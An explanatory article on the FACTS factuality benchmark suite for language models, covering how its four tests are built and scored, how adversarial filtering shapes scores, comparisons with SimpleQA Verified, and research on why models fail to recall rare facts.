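# The FACTS factuality benchmark and what a score below 70% means for frontier language models

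## The DeepMind benchmark and the below-70% result

The FACTS Benchmark Suite is a set of four tests of factual accuracy for large language models. Google DeepMind launched it on 9 December 2025 with Kaggle, a data science platform that Google owns, and published results for 15 models the same day. All 15 had an overall accuracy below 70%. Google's Gemini 3 Pro came first with 68.8%, according to Google DeepMind's launch post, *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025).

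That 68.8% is an average over four different tasks: answering trivia from memory, answering harder questions with a search engine, answering questions about pictures, and writing about a document without adding anything to it. It is not a score for general knowledge. The closest test to that is the trivia one, Parametric, where Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 76.4% of questions that the designers had filtered for difficulty. It got 46.1% on the picture questions.

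### How a model comes to state falsehoods

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and produces more text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes its structure as layers of simple connected units, where each connection has a strength, or weight. These weights are the model's parameters. During pre-training, the first stage of building a model, developers feed it an enormous quantity of text, usually with the task of predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word), and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. The finished model produces its answers about a boxer's record or the boiling point of a chemical from these weights, and it contains no list of facts that an engineer could read and correct. A test is "closed-book" when the model answers from its parameters alone, with no search and no supplied document.

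A language model learns to write fluently from pre-training text that isn't labeled as true or false. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language companion to a research paper with the same title, explains why some mistakes disappear as models grow and others do not. Spelling and matching brackets follow consistent patterns, so a model with enough examples gets them right nearly every time. A pet's birthday follows no pattern. If the date appeared only once in the training text, or never, the model can still produce a sentence with a wrong date that reads as smoothly as a correct one. Such plausible falsehoods are usually called hallucinations.

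In one example from the research paper, Adam Kalai and his coauthors asked three popular models in May 2025 for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Each model gave a different title and year, and none was correct. One model invented the title "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", which is plausible for a computer science dissertation.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, also proved that some errors of this kind follow from the statistics of pre-training, even if the training text contains no errors. The proof goes through an easier job. Take a mixture of statements, half of them valid and half of them false ones picked at random, and use the model to sort them: a statement counts as valid if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. The model's error rate when it writes freely is then tied to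 its error rate as a sorter:

writing error rate ≥ 2 × sorting error rate − V/E − δ

V is the number of valid statements and E is the number of plausible false ones. For birthdays, V/E is tiny, since each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The last term, δ, measures how badly the model's probabilities match the frequencies in its training text, and Kalai and colleagues argue that it is small after pre-training. So if a model cannot distinguish true birthdays from false ones, it must write false ones fairly often.

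For facts without a pattern, the bound is simpler. The share of facts that occur exactly once in the training text estimates the share that never occur there. If 20% of birthdays occur only once, one should expect a freshly pre-trained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. This applies before later training, which can teach the model to answer "I don't know". A model that always gave that answer would avoid these errors but would be useless.

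### True, or supported by the source

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a fixed rule for scoring the answers, which lets researchers compare models. In a factuality benchmark, the rule has to specify what the answers are checked against. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), the technical paper on the suite, separates two cases. In the first, the model answers a question from its parameters or from the web, and the answer is correct if it matches the facts about the world. In the second, the user supplies material, such as a contract or a photograph, and the answer has to be "grounded", meaning that the material supports it.

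An answer can be grounded in its source and still be false. Suppose a company's annual report misstates its revenue and a user asks for a summary based only on the report. A summary that repeats the wrong figure is grounded but false. If the model instead silently substitutes the right figure from elsewhere, the summary is true but ungrounded, and the FACTS test on documents would fail it. Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025), who built the first version of that test, say explicitly in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* that the model must leave outside knowledge aside even where it conflicts with the document. That requirement is sensible for a tool that summarises contracts, but meeting it is different from knowing facts, and the test makes up a quarter of the FACTS Score. Below, "factuality" covers both whether the statements in an answer are true and whether they are supported by a source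 that the model was told to use.

### The four tests

Parametric consists of short closed-book questions whose answers are all in Wikipedia. A typical question is who played harmonica on the theme song of the 1970s television series *The Rockford Files* (the answer is Tommy Morgan).

In the Search test, each model gets the same web search tool and answers questions that often require several look-ups in a row. For one question, the model must identify three boxers from their appearances at the 1960 and 1964 Olympics, then add up their birth years.

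FACTS Multimodal pairs a question with an image. To pass, a response must include the essential facts from a list that human annotators wrote, and it must not contradict that list, the image or common knowledge. In one published example, a model was asked for the genus of a small brown butterfly. It identified the family correctly but failed because it gave the genus as *Thymelicus* instead of *Racta*.

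Grounding gives the model a document and a request, such as to summarize the document or answer a question about it. The documents average about 2,500 tokens, with a maximum of 32,000. A response fails if it makes even one informative claim that the document doesn't support, or if it is too vague to meet the request.

The percentages from these tests measure different kinds of failure. A response fails Parametric when it misses or misstates one fact, while a page of otherwise sound summary can fail Grounding because of one unsupported sentence. A language model grades all four tests by comparing each response with a reference answer, a list of facts or the supplied document.

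Each test has a public and a private set of questions:

| Test | Public | Private | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding | 860 | 859 | 1,719 |
| Multimodal | 711 | 811 | 1,522 |
| Parametric | 1,052 | 1,052 | 2,104 |
| Search | 890 | 994 | 1,884 |
| All four | 3,513 | 3,716 | 7,229 |

The 3,513 examples in Google DeepMind's announcement are only the public part of the FACTS suite. With the part that is not public, the suite is a little more than twice as large, and the published scores come from both parts.

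Questions are held back because anything on the open web can end up in a model's training text, even unintentionally. A model trained on the questions and answers would score well without being any more reliable. Kaggle therefore keeps the private sets, runs all the evaluations and publishes the results on a leaderboard that stays open to new models. FACTS is one of several suites it hosts this way; Aaron and Risdal's *Introducing Community Benchmarks on Kaggle* also mentions one from Meta.

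This arrangement protects the questions, but it does less to make the benchmark look independent. VentureBeat's *The 70% factuality ceiling* describes Kaggle as Google's data science unit, so one company designed the test, owns the organisation that runs it and makes the top-scoring model. This overlap is not evidence of favouritism, but it makes the public half of the questions valuable, because outsiders can run those themselves.

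The benchmark tested models, which developers can reach through a programming interface, rather than the chat products most people use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates the difference with GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other components. ChatGPT may search the web to answer a trivia question, but GPT-5 had to answer the Parametric questions without web search.

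### The FACTS Score

On each test, accuracy is the number of correct responses as a share of all questions, so a model that declines to answer gets no more credit than one that answers wrongly. Cheng and colleagues average the accuracy on the public and private sets to get one figure per test, and then take the plain average of the four:

FACTS Score = (Grounding + Multimodal + Parametric + Search) / 4

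For Gemini 3 Pro this gives (69.0 + 46.1 + 76.4 + 83.8) / 4 = 68.8.

The table below has six of the 15 models, including the top three and the last. All figures are percentages from Cheng and colleagues.

| Rank | Model (developer) | FACTS Score | Grounding | Multimodal | Parametric | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 68.8 | 69.0 | 46.1 | 76.4 | 83.8 |
| 2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 62.1 | 74.2 | 46.9 | 63.2 | 63.9 |
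| 3 | GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 61.8 | 69.6 | 44.1 | 55.8 | 77.7 |
| 5 | o3 (OpenAI) | 52.0 | 36.2 | 39.9 | 57.1 | 74.8 |
| 6 | Claude 4.5 Opus (Anthropic) | 51.3 | 62.1 | 39.2 | 30.6 | 73.2 |
| 15 | Grok 4 Fast (xAI) | 36.0 | 43.1 | 17.7 | 15.8 | 67.3 |

These models date from 2025, but the top score had barely changed by March 2026, when the newsletter The Aggregate Digest listed Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first with 67.71%.

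In the fifth and sixth rows of the ranking, less than a point separates o3 from Claude 4.5 Opus overall, but the average hides large differences. Claude 4.5 Opus was 26 points better at keeping to a document, and o3 was 26 points better at recalling facts from memory. Of the two, Claude 4.5 Opus is therefore the better choice for summarising case files, and o3 for answering quiz questions offline. Cheng and colleagues also recommend looking at the tests separately for the fullest picture, and offer the average FACTS Score as a convenience for comparison.

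The Multimodal test lowers the leading score the most. No model got half of its picture questions right, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 46.9%. Without that test, Gemini 3 Pro would average 76.4% on the remaining three. The overall score also weights all four tests equally, although Multimodal has the fewest questions (1,522, against 2,104 for Parametric). If every question had the same weight instead, Gemini 3 Pro would score about 70.2%, and "all models below 70%" would no longer be true.

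Neither weighting is the correct one, because there is no natural way to weigh identifying a butterfly against summarising a court ruling. A plain average of the four tests is at least simple. But the 70% line has no significance of its own, and the best model, Gemini 3 Pro, is very close to it at 68.8%. Cheng and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval for each test but not for the average. For Gemini 3 Pro, these intervals range from 1.6 points either way on Search to 3.6 on Multimodal. If the errors on the four tests are independent, the interval for its average is about 1.2 points either way, which puts the upper end at 70%. Gemini 3 Pro's lead over the next model is far larger than that, but the 0.3-point gap between Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 could easily be due to chance.

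The average can also rise while one of its parts falls. From Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro, the FACTS Score rose by 6.7 points. Google DeepMind's announcement highlights a 55% lower error rate on Search, where wrong or missing answers fell from 36.1% of the total to 16.2%, and a 35% lower error rate on Parametric. But accuracy on Grounding dropped from 74.2% to 69.0%, a difference larger than the margins of error, and Multimodal stayed about the same. The newer model was much better at finding and recalling facts but somewhat worse at keeping to a document it was given.

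## Answering from memory: how hard questions were chosen

The 15 models scored between 15.8% and 76.4% on FACTS Parametric, the suite's closed-book test of 2,104 short questions. These percentages depend heavily on the choice of questions, because the designers removed every question that any of five other models could answer.

### From user queries to a test set

Cheng and colleagues began with questions that reflect the interests of many users. Popular questions tend to be easy, so the researchers then picked the least frequent topics among those that qualified. Several of the published examples read like search-engine queries, such as "kevin abstract hometown" (the musician comes from Corpus Christi, Texas) and "cristian mijares record" (the boxer has 59 wins, 9 losses and 2 draws).

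Language models then screened the questions for form. Each question had to ask for one fact and have one correct answer, which had to be a short name, number or term. Yes-or-no questions did not qualify, because a model can guess the answer. The fact also had to stay the same over time or carry a date. "Who was the US president in 1995?" is acceptable, but the same question about the current president is not. The boxing record meets this condition only if Mijares never fights again. Some numeric questions accept a range of answers. The reference answer for the boiling point of triphosgene, a chemical compound, is 206 °C, and anything from 203 to 206 °C counts as correct.

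Next, Gemini 2.5 Pro looked up a provisional answer to each question with a search engine. The team kept a question only if a Wikipedia page in the search results supported that answer. Researchers widely assume that every large model was trained on Wikipedia. A model that misses one of these questions was therefore probably trained on the relevant page, but either did not learn the fact or cannot retrieve it.

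Adversarial filtering is the step that matters most for the score. It means keeping only the questions that a chosen set of models fail to answer. The team put the questions to five strong open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, without giving them a search tool, and dropped every question that at least one model answered correctly.

Finally, three human annotators from outside the company checked each remaining question. They saw the provisional answer and a link, but were told to search the web rather than rely on the link alone. They marked an answer as inaccurate if reliable sources contradicted it, if they found nothing to support it, or if sources disagreed. They also had to find a Wikipedia page that confirmed the fact, and questions without one were dropped. When a small correction could fix a question, the annotators supplied it and another annotator decided whether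 to accept the result.

These human checks matter more after adversarial filtering, because a wrong provisional answer makes a question look hard. The filter counted an answer as correct if it matched Gemini's. If Gemini was wrong, all five models could give the true answer and the question would still be kept. Suppose, hypothetically, that 200 of 10,000 provisional answers are wrong, and that the filter keeps a fifth of the questions with right answers. It would then keep 1,960 good questions and nearly all of the 200 bad ones, raising the share of wrong answers from 2% to about 9%. If the annotators miss a wrong answer, models that answer that question correctly are marked wrong.

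### What the filter does to the score

Imagine 1,000 questions, of which 800 are easy and 200 are hard. A model answers 98% of the easy ones and 60% of the hard ones correctly:

unfiltered score = (0.98 × 800 + 0.60 × 200) / 1,000 = 90.4%

If a filter now removes the 800 easy questions, the same model scores 60%. Nothing about the model has changed.

The unfiltered score also can't be calculated from the filtered score alone. If 950 of the questions had been easy and 50 hard, the model would have scored 96.1% before filtering and still 60% after it. Calculating the unfiltered score would require knowing how many questions the filter removed and how well the model does on them. Cheng and colleagues' account of the filtering gives neither.

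Gemini 3 Pro's 76.4% on Parametric therefore means it correctly answered about three quarters of a set of questions that five strong open-weight models had all missed. Those models would score close to zero on the same set, although they can answer many everyday questions, so a model can score low on Parametric and still know a lot.

Parametric also counts each question once and favours less frequent topics, while real users ask common questions far more often than rare ones. Like the filter, this makes the score lower than the accuracy a typical user would see on short factual questions. The Wikipedia requirement probably raises the score, because it excludes facts that appear only in a trade journal or a local archive, which models are likely to recall less well than facts from an encyclopedia.

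Cheng and colleagues filtered the questions so that leading models would not soon score close to 100%. A test that every model passes cannot be used to rank them. Filtering also magnifies the differences between models. Suppose a second model correctly answers 97% of the easy questions in the first example and 30% of the hard ones. Before filtering, the two models score 90.4% and 83.6%. Afterwards, they score 60% and 30%. Filtered questions are therefore good for comparing models and tracking progress, but poor for estimating how often a model is wrong in general.

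### SimpleQA and its corrected version

OpenAI had already built a test of this kind, SimpleQA, in 2024. Older trivia sets such as TriviaQA had become too easy to separate the best models, according to *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024). SimpleQA has 4,326 short questions, and GPT-4o and Claude both scored below 50% on it. Human workers wrote the questions, and OpenAI chose them to be difficult for GPT-4, according to *SimpleQA Verified* by Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own tests of language models.

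SimpleQA quickly became a standard test, but *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) found wrong reference answers, many near-identical questions and a bias towards science and technology. Of the 4,326 questions, 119 asked for the founding dates of Colombian municipalities. Almost a third of all the answers were dates, so a model that was unusually bad at recalling dates would have seemed worse at recalling facts in general than it was.

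Haas and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Google Research cut the set to 1,000 questions in steps and measured Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 score after each one. F1 combines accuracy on all questions with accuracy on those the model attempted. Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted 98.9% of the final set, so its F1 is almost the same as its accuracy on all questions.

| Step | Questions left | Gemini 2.5 Pro (F1, %) |
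|---|---|---|
| Original SimpleQA | 4,326 | 55.1 |
| Keep one question per source document | 3,095 | 54.3 |
| Remove near-duplicates | 2,664 | 54.4 |
| Remove questions whose sources restrict AI crawlers | 1,855 | 55.0 |
| Balance answer types and topics | 1,218 | 54.0 |
| Remove or correct questions with conflicting sources | 1,073 | 56.5 |
| Accept a range for numeric answers | 1,073 | 58.4 |
| Remove the easiest questions | 1,000 | 55.6 |

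The steps up to topic balancing removed 72% of the questions but barely changed the score. Correcting the reference answers had a larger effect, raising the score from 54.0 to 58.4. For a question about how many people visited Edinburgh Castle in 2018, the reference answer is 2,111,578. Under the original grading instructions, an answer of 2,111,532, just 46 fewer, counted as wrong. The corrected version accepts any answer within about 5% of the reference.

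The last step was a small case of adversarial filtering. Haas and colleagues discarded the 73 questions that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all answered correctly, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell by 2.8 points. If one treats F1 as accuracy, Gemini 2.5 Pro went from about 627 correct answers out of 1,073 to 556 out of 1,000, so it must have answered about 71 of the 73 discarded questions correctly. Removing them undid more than half of the gain from the corrected answers.

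The filter for Parametric was much stricter, since a correct answer from any one of the five models was enough to remove a question. If each filter model independently had a 50% chance of answering a question correctly, the question would remain 87.5% of the time under the SimpleQA Verified rule (1 − 0.5³) and 3.1% of the time under the Parametric rule (0.5⁵). Real models often miss the same questions, which narrows the difference, but the Parametric rule still removes far more questions of medium difficulty.

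Yet Gemini models score higher on Parametric than on SimpleQA Verified. Gemini 3 Pro gets 76.4% on Parametric and 72.1% on SimpleQA Verified, while Gemini 2.5 Pro gets 63.2% and 54.5%. Parametric drew on what users ask about and required a Wikipedia page, whereas SimpleQA's workers often chose very obscure details, such as the number of games that Matija Radović played for Hofstra University's basketball team in 2017–18. Readers can't judge how hard a benchmark's questions are from its name or how strictly they were filtered.

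Comparisons over time are more useful within one benchmark. Alongside the FACTS results, Google DeepMind reported that scores on SimpleQA Verified rose from 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 72.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. With 1,000 questions, chance accounts for about 3 points either way on each score, so the 17.6-point improvement is too large to be chance. Better recall is a more likely cause than training on leaked answers. Leaked answers are a possible explanation because the SimpleQA questions have been public since 2024, and Epoch AI suspects that another model, Qwen3-Max-Instruct, was trained on them. But Gemini's error rate fell by a similar proportion on both tests, by 39% on SimpleQA Verified and 35% on Parametric, and Google DeepMind did not publish any of the Parametric questions until the day it announced the results.

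The next Gemini model scored a little higher in a comparison from June 2026. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, gives accuracies on SimpleQA Verified of 75.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 57.9% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 46.2% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 45.3% for GPT-5.4. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored about 20 percentage points higher than any earlier open-weight model in the comparison.

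The low figures for Claude and GPT reflect how often these models declined to answer as well as what they can recall. When Epoch AI asked the questions without further instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined to answer 64% of them and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%. On 27 August 2026 Epoch AI began telling models that a wrong guess carries no penalty, and withdrew its older scores. Among the models it retested, the average share of declined questions fell from 15% to under 1%. Scores from before that date, including the DeepSeek figures, measure something somewhat different from later ones.

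### The objection that the test favours Gemini

Google built Parametric, used a Gemini model to write the provisional answers and grade the responses, and reported that Gemini models came first and second. The provisional answers may have biased the test in favor of Gemini models.

Cheng and colleagues base their case for the test's fairness on its open-weight filter models and human checks. They chose open-weight models to keep the filter separate from the commercial models being evaluated. *SimpleQA Verified* offers some evidence that this separation matters. Its filter models included GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. GPT-4o scored 3.5 points lower on it than on the original SimpleQA, and the two direct successors of Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 4.0 and 4.4 points lower. Most other models' scores changed by less than 2 points, and o4-mini's rose by 2.9. A filter seems to lower the scores of the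 models in it and their close relatives, although Gemini 2.5 Flash, a successor to the third filter model, lost only 1.4 points.

Cheng and colleagues describe the five models in their filter only as strong and open-weight. Google's Gemma models are open-weight, and if one of them was among the five, the filter may have made the test slightly harder for Gemini.

This defence covers the filter but not the provisional answers, which entered the process earlier. A question could reach the filter only if Gemini 2.5 Pro had found an answer with Wikipedia support, so the pool favours facts that this model can look up. That doesn't mean Gemini also remembers them better than its rivals do. Working from memory, Gemini 2.5 Pro got 36.8% of the final questions wrong or left them unanswered, even though its own searches had produced the provisional answers. Gemini models could also have a subtler advantage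 in interpreting the questions. A query like "cristian mijares record" doesn't specify the kind of record, and a Gemini model may be more likely to interpret it the way another Gemini model did. The annotators had to reject ambiguous questions, which limits this effect, but they were checking an answer they could already see and may have accepted an interpretation they would not have chosen themselves.

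The best evidence on whether the provisional answers favored Gemini comes from questions that Google did not write. In Haas and colleagues' results on OpenAI's original SimpleQA, graded by an OpenAI model, Gemini 2.5 Pro leads GPT-5 by 4.6 points in F1 and o3 by 5.1. On Parametric, it leads them by 4.1 and 6.2 points. A large advantage from the provisional answers should have made its lead clearly bigger on Parametric than on SimpleQA, but the leads are similar. This comparison is imperfect because OpenAI selected the SimpleQA questions to be hard for GPT-4, which may have hurt later OpenAI models too. However, DeepSeek, a competitor of Google, also found a Gemini model far ahead on recall. Not every Gemini model did well on Parametric, either. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 30.7%, well below GPT-4.1's 51.5%. A bias of a point or two remains possible and would matter for close rankings, but it cannot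 explain why Gemini 3 Pro scored almost 18 points more than Grok 4, the best model from another company.

### Why rare facts are harder to recall

Both benchmarks concentrate on rare facts, which models are worst at recalling. The survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that accuracy falls non-linearly as facts become less frequent in the training text, and that a model often needs disproportionately more data to learn a rare fact than a common one. Larger models recall more facts overall, but *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) cites several earlier studies in which the gap between common and rare facts persisted as models grew. *RPDR* (2026) notes that models also tend to confuse rare facts with more popular ones. This helps explain why a wrong answer about an obscure person so often sounds reasonable.

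*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models and found that the best of them store nearly all the facts in the test but often fail to retrieve them. It concluded that these models' errors on rare facts are mostly not caused by a failure to store those facts in their parameters, which was the usual explanation until recently.

Their method separates storage from retrieval by changing the prompt. One fact they test is that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. To test for storage, the researchers give the model a Wikipedia article up to just before the fact appears, and have it continue the sentence or answer a question about what comes next. This resembles pre-training. To test for retrieval, they ask about the fact without the article, in two wordings and in two directions: where Oasis played its first gig, and which band played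 its first gig at the Boardwalk. The model answers every question eight times. A fact counts as stored if more than half of the gradable answers are right on at least one of the two storage tasks, and as known if more than half are right on each of the four retrieval questions.

The test set, WikiProfile, has 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored between 95% and 98% of them. Without time to reason before answering, the leading models still failed to recall between a quarter and a third of the facts. The researchers then compared facts from the least-viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages with facts from the most-viewed fifth. For Gemini 3 Pro the results were:

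| | Most-viewed pages | Least-viewed pages | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored | 99.5% | 94.5% | 5.0 points |
| Recalled directly, as a share of stored facts | 84.6% | 63.3% | 21.3 points |
| Recalled after reasoning, as a share of stored facts | 95.9% | 83.4% | 12.5 points |

Most of the difference between popular and rare facts therefore came from retrieval. Letting the model write out intermediate reasoning before its answer, called thinking, helped most with the rare facts, even though a question about where a band first played requires no reasoning. Calderon and colleagues suggest that the extra text leads the model to the stored fact, much as a person may recover a name by thinking about related things. In support of this, with thinking, models got right 40–65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly, compared with no more than about 20% of those they had not stored.

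The direction of a question also affects recall. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its stored facts when the question ran in the same direction as the Wikipedia text, and 74% when it was reversed. In multiple-choice form, the reversed questions were no harder than the others, so the models could recognise answers that they could not produce. A multiple-choice test would therefore make a model's memory look better than Parametric does, because Parametric requires the model to produce the answer.

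Part of the contrast between storage and recall comes from the definitions. A model gets credit for storing a fact if it passes either of two tasks, but gets credit for knowing it only if it passes all four questions. A model with a 92% chance of passing each question independently would "know" only 72% of the facts. This affects the comparison between popular and rare facts less, because both groups face the same criteria. However, storage is so close to 100% in both groups that any gap in storage between them would have to be small.

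DeepSeek's results fit the same account. On SimpleQA Verified, the larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 45.0% without thinking and 57.9% with the most thinking, while the smaller DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 23.1% and 34.1%. Thinking helped both models, but the smaller one with the most thinking still scored lower than the larger one with none. Among Google's Gemma models, Calderon and colleagues found that the share of facts a model had not stored and could not otherwise answer questions about fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion. Missing knowledge is therefore still a large part of the problem for small models.

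How far this applies to Parametric is uncertain. Its facts also come from Wikipedia, so the leading models may have stored many of the facts they get wrong. But Parametric kept only questions that five other models had failed to answer correctly. WikiProfile had no such filter, which may well select the facts that models store least reliably. The answers are usually easy to look up. When Haas and colleagues gave models tools such as web search, scores on SimpleQA Verified were nearly perfect.

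## Answering from web search, documents and images

A single look-up answers most trivia questions, so FACTS Search uses 1,884 questions that need more than one. Gemini 3 Pro scored highest with 83.8% and Gemini 2.5 Flash lowest with 60.0%. The other two tests were harder, with scores from 29.3% to 74.2% on Grounding and from 17.7% to 46.9% on Multimodal. A model can be strong in one of these skills and weak in another. Gemini 2.5 Pro came second of 15 on Parametric and first on both Grounding and Multimodal, but 13th on Search.

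### Search

Cheng and colleagues made the search questions difficult by choosing obscure subjects and by asking questions with several steps, or "hops", where each look-up depends on an earlier one. A model may remember one of the facts needed, but it is less likely to remember them all. Questions about information that is on the web but in no model's training data would be ideal, but Cheng and colleagues decided against requiring this because models differ in their training data and cutoff dates, which makes it hard to find questions that are new to all of them.

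The questions come in four subsets:

| Subset | Questions | How the team obtained them | Example (answer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Tail | 328 | People wrote them | How many solo studio albums the person with the most-followed Instagram account in 2017 had released by then (two) |
| Wiki Two-Hop | 932 | Software disguised the subject of a simple question | The month of 2017 in which the European Medicines Agency gave "orphan" status to a drug identified only by a database number (October) |
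| Wiki Multi-Doc | 268 | Gemini combined facts from several Wikipedia articles | The sum of three boxers' birth years (5,821) |
| KG Hops | 356 | Software chained queries to Google's Knowledge Graph, a database of facts about people, places and things | The earliest film written by the creator of *The Sopranos* (*Grave of the Vampire*) |

Hard Tail questions are meant to require facts that don't appear on the first page of search results, or that no web page states word for word. For Wiki Two-Hop, the team began with simple questions about obscure subjects and replaced each subject's name with an indirect description. The team illustrates this with a famous subject, turning "What is the birthplace of John Lennon" into a question about the birthplace of Yoko Ono's spouse. This subset makes up half of the test. Search helped the Gemini models available at the time only slightly, raising their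 accuracy on these questions from 30% to 38%.

To answer the boxing question, a model has to find and add up the birth years of the British boxer who beat Vazik Kazarian at the 1960 Olympics, the Moroccan who competed in the same light welterweight event, and the Dane who boxed at both the 1960 and 1964 Games.

1. The 1960 results show that Kazarian, an Iranian, lost to Bobby Kelsey.
2. A biography of Kelsey gives his birth year as 1938.
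3. The only Moroccan in the event was Mohamed Boubekeur, who lost 5–0 to Clement Quartey of Ghana. The reference answer implies that he was born in 1941.
4. The question gives neither a name nor a weight class for the Dane. The model has to compare the Danish teams at the two Games or find a biography that mentions both. Either way leads to Børge Krogh, born in 1942.
5. The sum is 1938 + 1941 + 1942 = 5,821.

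No single step is difficult, but one wrong year makes the total wrong. If the errors are independent, a model that finds each birth year correctly 95% of the time would get the sum right only about 86% of the time (0.95³).

Three human raters used Google to check that each question's answer was correct, was the only one that fit, and was unlikely to change in the next five years. A question stayed in the set only if all three raters approved it on every point.

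All models use the Brave Search API and get the same description of how it works. When a model requests a search, the results are added to its context, and it can then search again or answer. Google DeepMind chose a shared tool so that the scores would reflect differences between models rather than search engines. This makes the comparison fairer, but Gemini could do better or worse with Google's own search engine than with Brave.

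Search narrows the gaps between the 15 models. The best and worst scores are 61 points apart on Parametric but 24 points apart on Search. Grok 4 Fast came last on Parametric with 15.8% but scored 67.3% on Search.

The models averaged between 3.2 and 4.7 searches per question, and those that searched more usually scored higher. Apart from Gemini 3 Pro, the ten models that averaged about four searches or more scored between 65% and 78%, while the four that averaged fewer than 3.7 scored between 60% and 65%. Gemini 3 Pro was the exception, scoring highest with only 3.4 searches per question. It also has the best recall of the 15 models, so it may have needed fewer searches because it could supply some of the facts from memory.

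### Gemini's part in the Search questions

The team used Gemini models to help choose questions for the Search test. Question writers checked that Gemini 1.5 could not answer the Hard Tail questions, even with search. The team also dropped Wiki Multi-Doc questions that Gemini could answer with standard search tools. Finally, the team removed every question in the four subsets that Gemini 2.5 Flash answered correctly without search, and that model then came last on the test.

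This filter may have put Gemini 2.5 Flash at a disadvantage. Imagine two equally good models that take a test of 1,000 questions. Each knows 200 answers from memory and finds 60% of the rest by searching, so each scores 68%. Now remove the 200 questions that the first model knows from memory. It scores 60% on the 800 that remain. If the second model knows a completely different 200, it keeps them all and scores 70%:

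(200 + 0.60 × 600) / 800 = 70%

In this example, the filter could lower a score by at most ten points, because two real models would know many of the same answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro probably loses some points too, as models related to the filter models seem to have done on SimpleQA Verified.

The filter does not fully explain the low scores of the two Gemini 2.5 models. GPT-5.1, which was not used in the filtering, scored 62.4%, between Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. As on Parametric, Gemini models might also have an advantage in interpreting the questions, because Gemini wrote the Wiki Multi-Doc subset and other questions draw on Google's Knowledge Graph. Cheng and colleagues do not estimate either effect. Small differences between Gemini and other models on this test are therefore hard to interpret, although Gemini 3 Pro's six-point lead over GPT-5 is larger than chance would produce.

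Cheng and colleagues also report two Search scores for Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Their overall ranking lists "Claude 4.5 Sonnet Thinking" at 74.5%, while their detailed Search results list "Claude 4.5 Sonnet" at 69.8%. The labels suggest separate runs, with and without extended reasoning, but one of the Search scores could be a mistake, because the same two labels have almost identical scores on Parametric, 29.0% and 28.9%. Using the lower Search score would reduce the model's FACTS Score from 49.1% to 47.9% but leave it in tenth place.

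### Grounding

Grounding is the oldest of the four tests. Google DeepMind's *FACTS Grounding* introduced it as a separate benchmark in December 2024, a year before the full suite. Each request includes a document and an instruction to use only that document. Medical documents make up 29% of the set and legal ones 22%, and the rest concern technology, finance and retail. In about three in five requests, the model must find a fact or find and summarise information. The longest documents are roughly 20,000 words, but the average is about 1,600.

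Many models may have been trained on these documents, because they come from the open web. Jacovi and colleagues argue that this matters less than it would in a trivia test, because the requests are new and the test measures whether a model keeps to the document rather than whether it remembers it.

In one example, the document is a study from Foch Hospital in France that compares pregnancies in women aged 40 and over with those in women aged 25 to 35. The user asks for a summary of the study's outcomes for obstetric, fetal and neonatal complications. Suppose a model summarises all three correctly and then adds that chromosomal abnormalities become more common with the mother's age. The whole response fails if the study doesn't mention this, even though it is true.

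Judge models make this decision. One set of instructions that Jacovi and colleagues wrote for them uses a miniature document with two facts, that apples are red fruits and bananas are yellow fruits. The judge has to sort each sentence of a response into one of four categories:

| Sentence in the response | Category |
|---|---|
| Apples are red. | Supported |
| Bananas are green. | Contradictory |
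| Bananas are cheaper than apples. | Unsupported |
| Enjoy your fruit! | Needs no support |

The sentence about prices counts against the response even though it may well be true, because the document doesn't mention prices and the judge is instructed to use only trivial outside knowledge. Either of the two middle sentences would be enough to fail the response.

Longer responses are more likely to fail under this rule. If each claim has a 98% chance of being supported, independently of the others, a response with ten claims passes 82% of the time and one with thirty claims passes 55% of the time. The easiest way to raise a score would be to write as little as possible, so vague responses fail too. For example, a model asked for the main reasons a company's revenue fell in the third quarter could reply that the company "faced challenges". That reply fails because it gives no reasons, even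 though it contains no unsupported claims.

In version 1, a response failed for evasiveness only if all three judges found it inadequate. This check lowered the scores of the nine models in the first ranking by 0.4 to 2.9 points and moved Gemini 1.5 Flash from first place to second.

### Why Grounding scores fell in version 2

The best score when version 1 launched was 83.6%, by an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash. LLM Stats' *FACTS Grounding*, a page that collects results from developers, lists a higher score of 87.8% for a June 2025 preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro. That figure probably comes from the official leaderboard, since Google's technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), took its results on this test from Kaggle. On version 2, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest score of the 15 models, 74.2%, which was 13.6 points lower than the preview's score on version 1.

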